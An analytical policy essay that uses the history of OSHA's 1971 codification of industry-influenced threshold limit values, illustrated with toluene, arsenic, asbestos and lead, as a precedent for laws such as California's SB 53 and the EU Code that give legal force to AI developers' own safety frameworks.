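# Industry-written exposure limits in law, as a precedent for codifying AI safety frameworks

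## Exposure limits, AI safety frameworks and how private rules enter law

An occupational exposure limit sets the maximum amount of a hazardous substance that workplace air may contain. Governments, private associations and companies all publish such limits, but only some are binding. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), then the new federal regulator of workplace safety in the United States, turned about 400 of them into law. It took most of the figures from a private association's 1968 list, which relied heavily on industry data, and most of those figures are still law.

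Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI models have published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks from their models, which thresholds they use and what they do when a model reaches one. Two legal regimes now rely on these documents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and keep to it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) asks for a framework from developers of the most capable models who sign up to its safety chapter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws.

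In both cases, lawmakers gave legal force to rules that private parties had already developed. How far the history of exposure limits applies to AI safety frameworks depends on the details, starting with what an exposure limit is.

### Three kinds of limit, and one solvent

The private limit is the threshold limit value (TLV), published by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which despite its name is a private scientific association. A TLV is an airborne concentration that ACGIH believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day, over a working life, without harm. The Synergist's *The TLV Journey* traces the list to a committee formed in 1941 and the term to 1956. ACGIH considers only health when it sets a TLV, not cost or technical feasibility. Partly for that reason, it does not intend TLVs as legal standards, and OSHA repeats this disclaimer on its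 website.

A permissible exposure limit (PEL) is legally binding, so an employer whose workplace air exceeds it is breaking the law. OSHA sets PELs for most of the country, but some states, including California, run their own agencies with their own PELs.

The recommended exposure limit (REL) falls between the two, because a government body writes it but it is not legally binding. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, develops RELs and sends them to OSHA as advice.

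Concentrations in a workshop rise and fall during the day, so most of these limits apply to an average over the shift. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) gives the formula for an eight-hour shift:

E = (CaTa + CbTb + … + CnTn) ÷ 8

Each C is a concentration, and the T beside it is the number of hours it stays constant. E is the time-weighted average, the figure to compare with the limit.

Take a worker who uses toluene, a common solvent in paints and glues. For three hours the air around the worker holds 150 parts per million (ppm) of toluene vapour, and for the other five hours it holds 60. Three times 150 is 450, and five times 60 is 300. The sum is 750, and dividing by eight gives an average of 93.75 ppm. Here is how that shift compares with the four limits in OSHA's *Toluene*, a reference page on the solvent:

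| Limit | Shift average allowed or advised | Year | The 93.75 ppm shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA PEL | 200 ppm | 1971 | Under half the limit |
| NIOSH REL | 100 ppm | 1973 | Just inside |
| ACGIH TLV | 20 ppm | 2006 | 4.7 times the value |
| California PEL | 10 ppm | 2012 | 9.4 times the limit |

The shift is comfortably within the federal limit, and 150 ppm is also well below OSHA's separate cap on short bursts of toluene, which is generally 300 ppm. But the same exposure is several times what ACGIH recommends, and it would be illegal in California.

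The two limits differ partly because they are meant to prevent different harms. OSHA lists fatigue, confusion, dizziness and irritation of the eyes and airways as the health concerns behind its 200 ppm limit. ACGIH chose 20 ppm to guard against early changes in colour vision and against miscarriage. Someone reading "200 ppm" in the regulations cannot tell from the number which injuries the limit was meant to prevent.

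ACGIH lowered its toluene limit to 20 ppm in steps. NIOSH's *Toluene*, which reproduces OSHA's comments from a 1989 rulemaking, lists the private limit as 100 ppm, and the later *Toluene Toxicity*, from ATSDR, the federal agency that tracks toxic substances, lists it as 50 ppm. OSHA tried to lower its own limit to 100 ppm in 1989, but a court struck down the rule, and the 1971 limit remains in force.

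Most PELs descend from ACGIH's 1968 list, but the toluene limit comes from a consensus standard by another private body, the American Standards Association. OSHA's side-by-side tables, *Permissible Exposure Limits*, mark the toluene entry with that standard's number, "Z37.12-1967". Toluene is therefore a fair example of what happens to a private number after the law copies it, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the 1968 TLVs.

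### What a safety framework contains

No law required the first AI safety frameworks. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic's first version defined capability levels, set required protections for each, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The current version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still calls the policy "voluntary".

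OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is a good specimen of the newer type, because the company wrote it for regulators. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and also the public summary of the framework that the EU Code calls for. It covers four categories of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people
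- loss of human control over a model

The document sorts models into three tiers by capability for every risk except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It also describes how OpenAI tests models before release, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, protects model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and handles incidents. OpenAI promises to reassess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

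The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each area it tracks and attaches definite consequences to them. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level it also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate to that level.

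In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical threshold for its coming model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. It had delayed parts of development and release in the meantime, and it now judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

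The threshold changed what OpenAI did, even though the framework is voluntary. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, decided that Astra had crossed it and decided when the safeguards were good enough. An inspector can use an air sampler to check toluene levels against a limit of 200 ppm, but nobody has a comparable instrument for "Critical", and OpenAI describes its own determinations as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The safeguards are no easier to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the direction of the measures against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

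The top cyber tier in OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, but without the instruction to halt development. Instead, the newer document has a general rule, for every category, that OpenAI will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The more specific and demanding commitment is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI presents as its own approach and as going, in places, beyond what the law requires.

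The Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, is stricter than the Preparedness Framework on another point. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is close to the definition in SB 53, so the statute evidently did lower one of the company's thresholds.

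Neither text is settled. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way.

### Four ways a private text gains legal force

"Writing industry standards into law" can describe at least four legal arrangements. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the private author later changes the text.

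Under *fixed adoption*, a law copies a private text as it stood on one date, and later revisions have no legal effect. The PELs of 1971 are the standard example. ACGIH has kept revising its list, but an employer's duty under the federal limits has changed only when OSHA itself acted.

*Rolling adoption* gives legal force to a private text and to each later revision of it. This keeps the law current with the science, but it also lets a private body change people's legal duties without a vote or a hearing. American chemical safety law has a mild version. OSHA requires the safety data sheet for a hazardous chemical to list both the TLV and the PEL, so a sheet for toluene has to show 20 ppm as the TLV and 200 ppm as the PEL. If ACGIH lowers its value again, the sheet has to disclose the new one, but employers still only have to meet the 200 ppm limit.

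An *own-plan duty* requires a company to write its own safety plan and follow it. SB 53 imposes this kind of duty. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the statute does not specify what standards or methods a framework must use, but requires the company to follow the framework it writes. When the company revises the plan, its legal duty changes too.

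The last arrangement is the *recognised compliance route*, a voluntary text that a regulator accepts as one way for a company to show it has met a legal duty. Under the EU Code, for example, a developer can sign the code and cite it as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, or try to show compliance by other means. Changing the text changes what the regulator will accept from companies that use this route, but not the underlying duty.

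A single document can enter law by more than one of these routes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework meets California's requirement that the company have its own plan, and in Europe it summarises the framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code.

### The claim

The exposure limits adopted in 1971 seem at first to show that writing an industry's own standards into law locks in weak protection and gives it official approval. OSHA itself calls many of its PELs "outdated and inadequate" and advises employers to consider the stricter limits of other bodies. Safety News Alert's *OSHA releases revised PEL tables with new voluntary limits* reported that when the agency published its comparison tables, its head at the time, David Michaels, warned that complying with the "antiquated PELs" would not guarantee workers' safety. A regulator has little reason to issue such a warning unless it expects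 employers to assume that legal exposure levels are safe.

But the claim bundles three questions, and the answers can come apart.

One concern is who wrote the rule. Private authorship does not always produce a laxer limit. For toluene, the limit set by ACGIH, a private body, is 20 ppm, while the federal limit is 200 ppm. But comparing today's values can't show whether industry influence weakened the early threshold limit values (TLVs) that OSHA copied.

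Another is who can change the rule and how easily. OSHA (2019) reports that since 1972 it has needed a formal rulemaking to alter any PEL, and that this has hindered its attempts to add or update them. AI frameworks are much easier to change. Anthropic (2026) lists four new versions of its policy between late February and late May 2026, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under SB 53, a developer may change its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Such a rule can hardly stay fixed the way the toluene limit did, but it could be loosened, and the 1971 case offers little guidance on that danger.

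OSHA wrote numerical limits into law, and with them a late-1960s view of which injuries counted. California's SB 53 instead requires companies to have a plan and follow it, but lets them set the thresholds. If weak protection gets locked in under SB 53, it will be through something like a habit of writing vague commitments, or of keeping the demanding ones in a separate document, rather than through an old number.

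## How the threshold limit values were set and how far industry shaped them

A committee of officials, academics and industry consultants wrote the 1968 list of threshold limit values (TLVs). Companies did not write it, but they held much of the evidence, chose how much of it to share and agreed some of the figures with the committee. Their role became more direct after 1970, when company toxicologists began drafting the case for limits on their own employers' products. The best-known criticisms of the TLVs draw heavily on the period after 1970, so they are weaker evidence than they seem about the 1968 limits, which became federal law.

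### A committee short of data

In the early 1940s many state and federal offices had no common list of safe concentrations. ACGIH appointed six men to compile one. According to The Synergist, they were William Fredrick (the chair), Warren Cook, Manfred Bowditch, Philip Drinker, Lawrence Fairhall and Alan Dooley. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) gives the most detailed account of what followed. ACGIH began as a body of federal, state and local officials, but within a few years it also admitted academics and known industry consultants. Its committee acknowledged in the 1940s that it was balancing health against cost to industry, whereas ACGIH now says it considers health alone.

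The committee could gather almost no evidence of its own. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards across general industry, and state agencies had few staff, little money and hardly any laboratories. University researchers depended on companies for funding, consulting work and access to factories. Employers therefore owned most of the data on what workers breathed and whether they fell ill, and no law required them to share it.

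Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who chaired the committee in the 1960s and 1970s, spent years asking companies for more data. In 1964 the committee tried publishing a notice of the changes it was considering, and companies replied with data that led to nine of that year's 23 additions. Even so, Stokinger called the situation "pathetic" when he reviewed the American chemical industry in 1965 and found only seven companies that had contributed significant basic data for new limits, two of which had made major contributions.

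Stokinger was making that complaint when he told a medical congress in October 1968 that "the TLVs are industry's values", a remark he published the following year. He immediately added that industry did not develop nearly enough data, and that companies alone were responsible for testing their own products. Lewis, a NIOSH scientist, repeated the argument almost point for point in *Principles and Practices of Industrial Air Standards* (1977), but called the limits "values for industry". Stokinger's remark is good evidence that the committee depended on companies but poor evidence that companies wrote the list, although on its own it sounds like an admission that industry set the limits.

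In the same address, Stokinger sorted 414 limits on the 1968 list by the evidence behind them:

| Evidence for developing or checking the limit | Limits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial experience | 157 | 38% |
| Analogy with another substance | 101 | 24% |
| Long-term inhalation tests on animals | 83 | 20% |
| Experiments on human volunteers | 45 | 11% |
| Long-term oral tests on animals | 18 | 4.5% |
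| Short-term inhalation tests on animals | 8 | 2% |
| Short-term oral tests on animals | 2 | 0.5% |

This breakdown matters more than most later evidence because it describes the list that OSHA copied. "Industrial experience" means plant medical records and studies of workers' health, so 38% is not the share of limits that rested on a company's word. Stokinger added that plant data mostly helped confirm limits the committee had already set. The 24% of limits based on resemblance to another chemical may be more worrying, because such resemblance is weak evidence no matter who supplies it.

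From 1963 the committee rechecked some limits together with the industries concerned. If a company had not published its data, committee members met its doctors and hygienists to go over their experience. For beryllium, quartz, uranium and vanadium pentoxide, which had published reports, the committee took whatever action it and industry had "mutually agreed upon" by letter. A one-day meeting with the chromate industry persuaded the committee that its limit prevented perforation of the nose and probably lung cancer, although Stokinger conceded that ten years of lower exposure was probably too short to be certain. These procedures gave companies a say in the result, and Stokinger's account of them does not mention workers' representatives.

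### Arsenic, asbestos and lead

Most early limits did not account for cancer. Stokinger said in 1956 that the committee had "side-stepped" the question, and that nickel carbonyl was the only substance whose limit allowed for cancer. The histories of arsenic and asbestos, which Castleman and Ziem reconstruct from committee files and published work, show the consequences.

The 1947 list set the limit for arsenic at 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In 1948 Hill and Faning published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer among workers at a factory that made an arsenic compound for sheep dip. The median concentrations in the factory's air were 71, 254, 373 and 696 micrograms. That same year the committee raised its limit to 500 without explanation, which put three of the four medians within the limit instead of one.

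ACGIH first published its reasons for the arsenic limit in 1962. It cited the experience of the American Smelting and Refining Company, whose medical director, Pinto, had sent Stokinger a confidential report the year before. Stokinger replied that it was "surprising to see what a clean bill of health" Pinto had produced, given the suspected link with lung cancer. The figures Pinto published in 1963 were much less reassuring. Smelter workers had more lung cancer than men in Washington State generally, whether Pinto had classed them as exposed to arsenic or unexposed. He later admitted that the unexposed group had also breathed low levels of arsenic. The limit of 500 micrograms per cubic meter became federal law in 1971, and OSHA replaced it with a limit of 10 in 1978.

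Nothing in this history shows that a company asked for the increase in 1948. The smelter's evidence came 13 years later and was used to defend a limit already on the list. It is therefore well documented that industry helped keep the arsenic limit, but not that it helped set it.

Asbestos is a similar case, except that the original number is known to have come from the government. In 1938 Dreessen and colleagues at the Public Health Service surveyed asbestos textile plants and tentatively recommended a limit of 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air. Workers exposed above that level clearly developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, but the survey also found early and moderate cases among people with less exposure. ACGIH adopted the figure in 1946 and kept it through 1970.

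Evidence against the asbestos TLV grew steadily in the meantime. In 1949 the British government reported that of 235 people whose deaths involved asbestosis, 31 also had cancer of the lung or its lining. By 1964 it was clear that asbestosis and work-related cancer were killing almost half of the people who installed asbestos insulation, although their average exposure was in the same broad range as the TLV.

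Several committee members had ties to the asbestos industry. Bowditch, one of the founders, was trying to fulfil a laboratory's contracts with the industry while he served. Arthur Vorwald assessed at least 30 suspected or proven cases of asbestosis and cancer while he was a member from 1951 to 1956, many of them for companies facing compensation claims. He also ran a confidential animal study that appears to have confirmed that asbestos causes cancer, which he never discussed in his publications. Paul Gross, who joined in 1964 and chaired the subcommittee on insoluble dusts, had done consulting work for the asbestos manufacturer Manville. Castleman and Ziem document these ties but do not show that any of the three men blocked a lower limit.

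The committee came close to a change just before it published the crucial 1968 list. A notice that year stated that no safe limit could yet be set for crocidolite, a variety of asbestos that causes the cancer mesothelioma, and recommended that workers exposed to it wear helmets with their own air supply. The notice invited comments, particularly from industry, and the committee dropped the idea before the list came out.

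Companies' influence on the limits themselves is clearest for lead. In 1957 the committee raised the limit from 0.15 to 0.20 milligrams per cubic metre, and ACGIH later observed that many industries had found the stricter level hard to achieve. When the committee reviewed the basis for its limit in 1970, it listed three unpublished communications, from the Lead Industries Association, Texaco and the American Smelting and Refining Company. Nobody could find the originals, and neither Stokinger nor Hervey Elkins, another long-serving member, could remember what they had contained. At a meeting that year a General Motors hygienist acknowledged that his company used 0.15 as its guideline. The committee then went back to 0.15, but the TLV in 1968 had been the weaker 0.20.

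### The count of 104 limits

ACGIH publishes a companion volume, the *Documentation*, that explains the basis for each TLV. Castleman and Ziem searched every chemical's entry in the 1986 edition for references to unpublished company letters, reports and conversations. When they found one, they judged from the full entry whether the information had been important in setting the limit or in classifying the substance as a carcinogen. They used no rigid criteria and expected other experts to arrive at slightly different lists. They counted manufacturers' safety data sheets as published sources, even when one contained a bare assertion, which was fairly generous to ACGIH.

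They found that unpublished company material was important for 89 substances and was the only basis for another 15. Together, these make up 104 of fewer than 600 chemicals, or over a sixth. For 25 of the 89, ACGIH named the person who supplied the information but not their employer. The preface to one volume of the *Documentation* describes written communications as an occasional supplement to published work, used when "substantiated by valid observation".

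Fifteen of the 104 limits, covering about one in 40 of the chemicals on the list, rested on company communications alone. Some later papers wrongly state that all 104 did.

Castleman and Ziem then tried to obtain the originals, drawing partly on the New Jersey Department of Health's 1985 requests for references on 67 substances. Nine of the 17 companies approached sent old documents or commented on their work. Castleman and Ziem also searched the committee's surviving files at NIOSH and asked Stokinger and Elkins, who had kept nothing on the chemicals. ACGIH had no files on them either, and its board refused access to the committee's minutes. Stokinger admitted that some of the information had come by telephone and had never existed on paper. The search turned up far less than half of the material.

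Some of the surviving evidence was slight. Western Electric's evidence on the solvent isophorone came to five sentences. ACGIH had cited observations from the rubber industry that years of breathing zinc stearate dust did no harm, but B.F. Goodrich, the source of those observations, said it had thrown away the correspondence and that there had been no organised study of its workers. The *Documentation* reported that none of six rats died in a DuPont experiment, but did not mention DuPont's finding that all six had shrunken testicles. It is unclear whether DuPont ever told the committee about this.

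Nobody can check a limit when the evidence for it is unavailable, even if every company reported honestly. A missing report isn't necessarily a false one, since many small companies and agencies of the period kept poor records.

### Company staff at the drafting table

In 1970 the committee brought in V.K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, as a liaison member. His colleague Theodore Torkelson became his alternate, and James Morgan of DuPont joined in 1972. The minutes show that the committee gave them primary responsibility for preparing the documentation on some of their own companies' major products. Torkelson's assignments included vinyl chloride, methyl chloride and the Dow pesticide Dursban. Morgan's included dimethyl sulfate, which only DuPont made in the United States.

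Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, compiled a fuller record for 1970 to 1988. Torkelson had handled more than 40 Dow products, and Morgan and a DuPont colleague another 20. Staff from Bayer and Exxon did similar work. ACGIH listed such people as consultants without an official vote and maintained that the full committee approved every TLV and bore collective responsibility. In practice, whoever wrote the documentation decided which studies the others would see. A meeting could cover 20 to 30 substances, and the members were unpaid volunteers with their own drafts to prepare.

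Dimethyl sulfate shows how much industry influence could matter. In 1971 West Germany cut its limit to 0.01 ppm after studies found cancer in exposed rats. Stokinger at first defended listing the substance as a human carcinogen. DuPont then sent him an unpublished study of its own workers, which found no excess of respiratory cancer but did not follow workers after they retired or left. By 1973 Stokinger was citing the study to argue against OSHA's treatment of the chemical. In 1977 the committee settled on a limit of 0.1 ppm, ten times the German one.

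Elkins, a Massachusetts health official, objected to this in his 1975 letter of retirement from the committee. He complained that volunteers had found the recommended limit for ethylene glycol intolerable within minutes or even seconds, and said he believed an industry representative had proposed it. In many cases, he wrote, such representatives recommended limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". He was accusing companies of protecting their own workers better than their proposed limits would protect everyone else's, which is a more serious charge than ignorance or optimism.

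### What bears on the 1968 list

Drafting by Dow and DuPont staff can't have shaped the limits that OSHA copied, because it began two years after the 1968 list came out. The count of 104 also comes from a later document, a 1986 volume that covers many more chemicals and gives new explanations for some of the older ones. Of the 15 limits based only on company material, just two cite material from before 1968: ethyl amyl ketone, with data from Shell, and a mixture of methylacetylene and propadiene, with data from Dow. The other 89 include a few company sources from before 1968, such as Shell's advice on diglycidyl ether in 1962 and Kodak's on ethylene dichloride in 1964. The share of the 1968 limits based at least partly on company material could be lower or higher than a sixth, and it can't be determined from the 1986 volume.

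Better evidence comes from the 1960s. Stokinger's table, his account of limits settled by mutual agreement, and the histories of arsenic, asbestos, lead and vinyl chloride all describe the 1968 list. The committee shelved a proposed cut to the vinyl chloride limit after meeting company representatives in 1966. By then, Dow had given the committee unpublished data on at least five to ten of its products. In September 1966 a DuPont safety subcommittee noted that reporting data to ACGIH was "particularly important" where the company thought a TLV was too low.

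Fixing the list at 1968 occasionally helped workers. On 1 April of that year a DuPont scientist told Stokinger, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed above the limits for two lead compounds used in petrol did not have significantly raised lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and decided to raise both limits, but it did not formally adopt the change until 1970, too late for the list that became law. Two decades later, Castleman and Ziem warned that federal protection against both compounds would weaken if OSHA adopted the TLVs then current.

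### Health effects or existing practice

Counting letters from companies can show where evidence came from, but not whether the limits were too high. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested this using the published studies of human exposure that ACGIH cited. They collected 80% of those references for the 1976 *Documentation* and kept the studies that recorded how many people were studied, how much they had breathed and how many suffered the effect that the limit was meant to prevent. They did the same for the 1986 edition, but looked only for studies that seemed to cover exposures at or below the limit.

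If nearly all workers are safe below a TLV, few people should be affected at exposures under the limit, and the share affected should rise as exposure increases relative to it. Roach and Rappaport measured such relationships with r², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another.

| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
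| Groups of people | 158 | 72 |
| People affected at or below the TLV | 17% | 14% |
| r², exposure as a multiple of the TLV against share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r², TLV against exposure in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

In the 1976 data, the number of people an exposure would harm had almost no relation to how far it was above or below the TLV. The TLVs were much more closely related to the concentrations the cited studies happened to measure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits reflected what the committee believed industry could already achieve, but they called the committee's precise reasons "a matter of conjecture".

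The second correlation supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to. More poisonous chemicals tend to have both lower limits and lower exposures in any sensible study, so the two would correlate somewhat even if the committee had considered only health. Choosing studies with exposures at or below the limit, as in the 1986 analysis, strengthens the correlation further. Some of the exposures were also of volunteers in test chambers, which don't show how low factories could keep exposures. The groups were small, with a median of about ten people, and many of the effects were mild irritation.

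Roach and Rappaport's check of ACGIH's claims against its sources is harder to dismiss. For 28 substances, they compared the effect that ACGIH said the 1976 limit would prevent with the findings of the studies it cited. In 21 cases, the studies had reported adverse effects below the limit. For toluene, where the federal limit is still 200 ppm, ACGIH had recommended 100 ppm because people lost some coordination at 200 ppm. But in an experiment it cited, all three subjects felt tired and sleepy after eight hours at 100 ppm, and one of two became drowsy at 50 ppm.

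In 1968, the year of the list, the committee's chairman, Stokinger, gave a reason for such choices. In a passage that Roach and Rappaport quote, he wrote that a decade or two of industrial experience could yield "realistic" limits without the large safety factors that led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". This stated policy fits Roach and Rappaport's reading well.

Henschler (1984), in *Exposure Limits*, reviewed about 150 chemicals on West Germany's official list and found that fewer than 10% of their limits had adequate support from animal tests, workplace experience or both. Many rested on one short experiment with too few animals. Henschler chaired the German commission, which began to set its own values only in 1968. Germany had copied the TLVs until then, so the finding applies indirectly to them as well. The lack of data is not itself evidence of bias, because a committee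 with no industry ties would have faced it too.

### "Industry-influenced" is the better description

The committee's leaders answered these criticisms differently. Stokinger, in a 1988 defence quoted by Roach and Rappaport, said that more than 40 years had produced "no instance of serious health effects" where exposures stayed at or below the TLVs. The case of the asbestos insulators makes that very hard to accept. Elkins, also a former chairman by then, hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants in a published response to Castleman and Ziem that year, partly agreeing with them. Mastromatteo, the chairman at the time, described TLVs as recommendations based on health and published science, with documentation for each, and acknowledged that they might not protect some unusually susceptible workers.

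Neither Mastromatteo's description nor "industry-written" fits the older limits. Government scientists chaired the committee, a federal survey supplied the asbestos figure, and Stokinger spent much of his time begging companies for data they preferred not to share. But companies influenced which facts the committee saw, and sometimes the final number. "Industry-written" fairly describes the documentation that Dow and DuPont staff drafted in the 1970s and 1980s, but that work began too late to affect the 1968 list.

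Benzene suggests that more industry control does not always mean a weaker limit. ACGIH's value in 1968 was a ceiling of 25 ppm. The following year, a rival standards body issued an average limit of 10 ppm that allowed short peaks above it. Stokinger described that body's exposure-limits committee as dominated by industry representatives. OSHA adopted the rival's limit.

AI developers have more control over their safety frameworks than the chemical companies had over the threshold limit values, because each developer writes its own. The two cases are more alike in who controls the evidence, since OpenAI ran most of the tests on Astra, much as employers in the 1960s held the medical records.

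### ACGIH's rules since the criticism

ACGIH responded at first mainly by changing its citations. The edition of the *Documentation* that began to appear in 1991 dropped the citations to unpublished company material and cited only published literature. Castleman and Ziem pointed out in 1994 that ACGIH had not reviewed the limits based on the dropped sources. One member recommended reconsidering the limit for ethylene oxide in light of what the revision had turned up, but the committee voted the proposal down. At that time the only conflict-of-interest rule was an understanding that members would raise any concern with the chairman.

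ACGIH later adopted a formal *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000), which the board revised in 2007. It requires members and consultants to disclose relevant jobs, investments, grants and consulting work in writing, and to discuss them in a closed session every year. A member with a conflict may have to stay out of discussion, voting and drafting on the matter, or resign if the conflict is severe. Failing to disclose a conflict leads to dismissal. Under these rules, Torkelson would at least have had to declare his work on Dow's products, and ACGIH would have had to decide whether he could continue.

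Outsiders still can't verify that the rules work, because ACGIH keeps the disclosures confidential and deliberates in private. It now shows its reasoning earlier, however. Under ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for Chemical Substances Committee (TLV®-CS) Handbook* (2025), subcommittee chairs assign an author to each substance, the subcommittee reviews the draft, and the full committee votes on whether to publish it as an intended change. The public then has at least one comment period before the committee can adopt the value. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2022) reserves a simple majority of seats on the sister committee, which covers physical hazards such as noise, for people from universities or government.

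ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* says that users of the current list must also consult the documentation behind each number. The federal limits from 1971 come with no such instruction, and the original evidence for some of them no longer exists.

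## The 1971 adoption and why most limits stayed where they were

The TLVs reached federal law through the government's purchasing rules. In 1936 Congress passed the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act, which set labour conditions for companies that sold to the federal government. *Occupational Safety and Health Law*, by Howard and Smith, traces the first federal workplace safety and health standards to this act. The Department of Labor, which wrote those standards, later used ACGIH's 1968 list to limit what contractors' employees could breathe, but these limits did not apply to factories without government contracts.

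### From a contract rule to national law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act) gave federal regulators authority over nearly every industry. For two years, section 6(a) of the act let OSHA adopt two kinds of existing standard without the public notice, comment and hearings that a new regulation needs. The first was national consensus standards, which came from recognised private bodies that had secured substantial agreement among the businesses and workers concerned. The second was established federal standards, which were safety rules already in force.

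The TLVs could hardly count as consensus standards, because employers and workers had not negotiated them and ACGIH published them only as recommendations. OSHA's 1971 notice, held in the ToxicDocs archive, names only the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the National Fire Protection Association as sources of consensus standards. OSHA copied the mandatory provisions of their standards and left out the advisory ones.

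The TLVs qualified instead as established federal standards, because the Walsh-Healey rules were in force on the cut-off date of 28 April 1971. Since the Department of Labor had already made ACGIH's advice compulsory for contractors, OSHA made it compulsory for everyone, while dropping ANSI's advice. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a request for public comment, reports that about 400 of the resulting limits came from the TLV list and about 25 from ANSI, then called the American Standards Association. The ANSI limits include those for toluene and benzene.

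OSHA published its air limits in May 1971 and reissued them in August. *Senco Products Inc*, a decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, describes what changed. The August version no longer referred to any ACGIH publication and instead printed tables of substances and limits, most of them from the 1968 ACGIH list. An employer could now read the federal limits without learning that a private association had written most of them. The August version also explained how to judge exposure to mixtures, which ACGIH had covered in an appendix that the May version did not specifically mention.

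OSHA held no public consultation on the August text. In its notice, also in ToxicDocs, it justified this by citing the exemption in section 6(a) and the need to warn employers before many of the standards took effect on 27 August.

The year of the copied list varied by industry. Construction limits come from the 1970 TLVs, while shipyards use the 1970 values for some operations and the 1968 values for others. The general industry list was three years old when it became law.

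### A minimum that Congress meant to be temporary

Congress knew it was accepting imperfect standards. In its 1970 report on the bill, the Senate committee wanted national rules "as rapidly as possible" and preferred ones "with which industry is familiar". It conceded that these might not be as effective or up to date as they should be, but thought they would immediately provide a nationwide minimum. Writing several hundred limits from scratch would have taken years, during which most workers would have had no federal limit at all.

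Workers gained something in 1971, even from the poorer limits. Before the OSH Act, separate federal laws protected particular groups, such as contractors' employees and dock workers. An employer outside those groups could exceed the TLV for asbestos or lead without breaking any federal limit. Afterwards, OSHA could enforce limits on more than 400 substances across general industry. The 1968 asbestos value did not protect people from cancer, but a plant whose dust levels were far above it now had to clean up its air.

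The Senate committee also called it "essential" that OSHA constantly improve and replace these first standards, but Congress wrote no timetable for this into the law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out the omission in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that a legal duty to review certain air pollution standards regularly had helped them update those standards. The OSH Act imposes no such duty on OSHA, so a 1971 limit stays in force indefinitely if the agency does nothing.

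### What section 6(b) demands

Since the two-year window closed, OSHA has had to use section 6(b) to create, modify or revoke a permanent standard. The agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and hold a public hearing if anyone requests one. For toxic substances, the act tells OSHA to choose the standard that best ensures, as far as feasible, that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after regular exposure for a whole working life. This is a more ambitious goal than anything in section 6(a), and courts have derived several demands from it:

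- Workers must face a significant risk of material harm under current conditions, and the new standard must substantially reduce it.
- Employers must be able to comply with technology that exists or that they can reasonably develop.
- The cost must not threaten an industry's long-term profitability or substantially change its competitive structure.
- Substantial evidence must support OSHA's findings, and the agency must answer significant evidence against them.

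Some of these tests are easier for OSHA to meet than they sound. In a case about lead, a federal appeals court held that the agency only had to show that a typical firm could meet the limit in most of its operations. OSHA could require levels that no plant had ever attained, provided that companies "acting vigorously and in good faith" could develop the means to reach them. It also does not have to show that a limit's benefits outweigh its costs.

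The main work is proving that a limit is feasible in every kind of workplace. Some courts have required separate findings for each industry, and dozens of industries may use a common solvent. OSHA officials told GAO that finding out how employers use a substance can be an enormous undertaking, because sometimes no source of information exists. Agency staff visit worksites to see what controls are possible, but these visits are usually not inspections, so employers can refuse them. Preparing an industry survey and getting it through White House review takes at least a year. If a rule would significantly affect many small businesses, OSHA must also convene a panel to consult them, which adds several months. Few other agencies have to do this.

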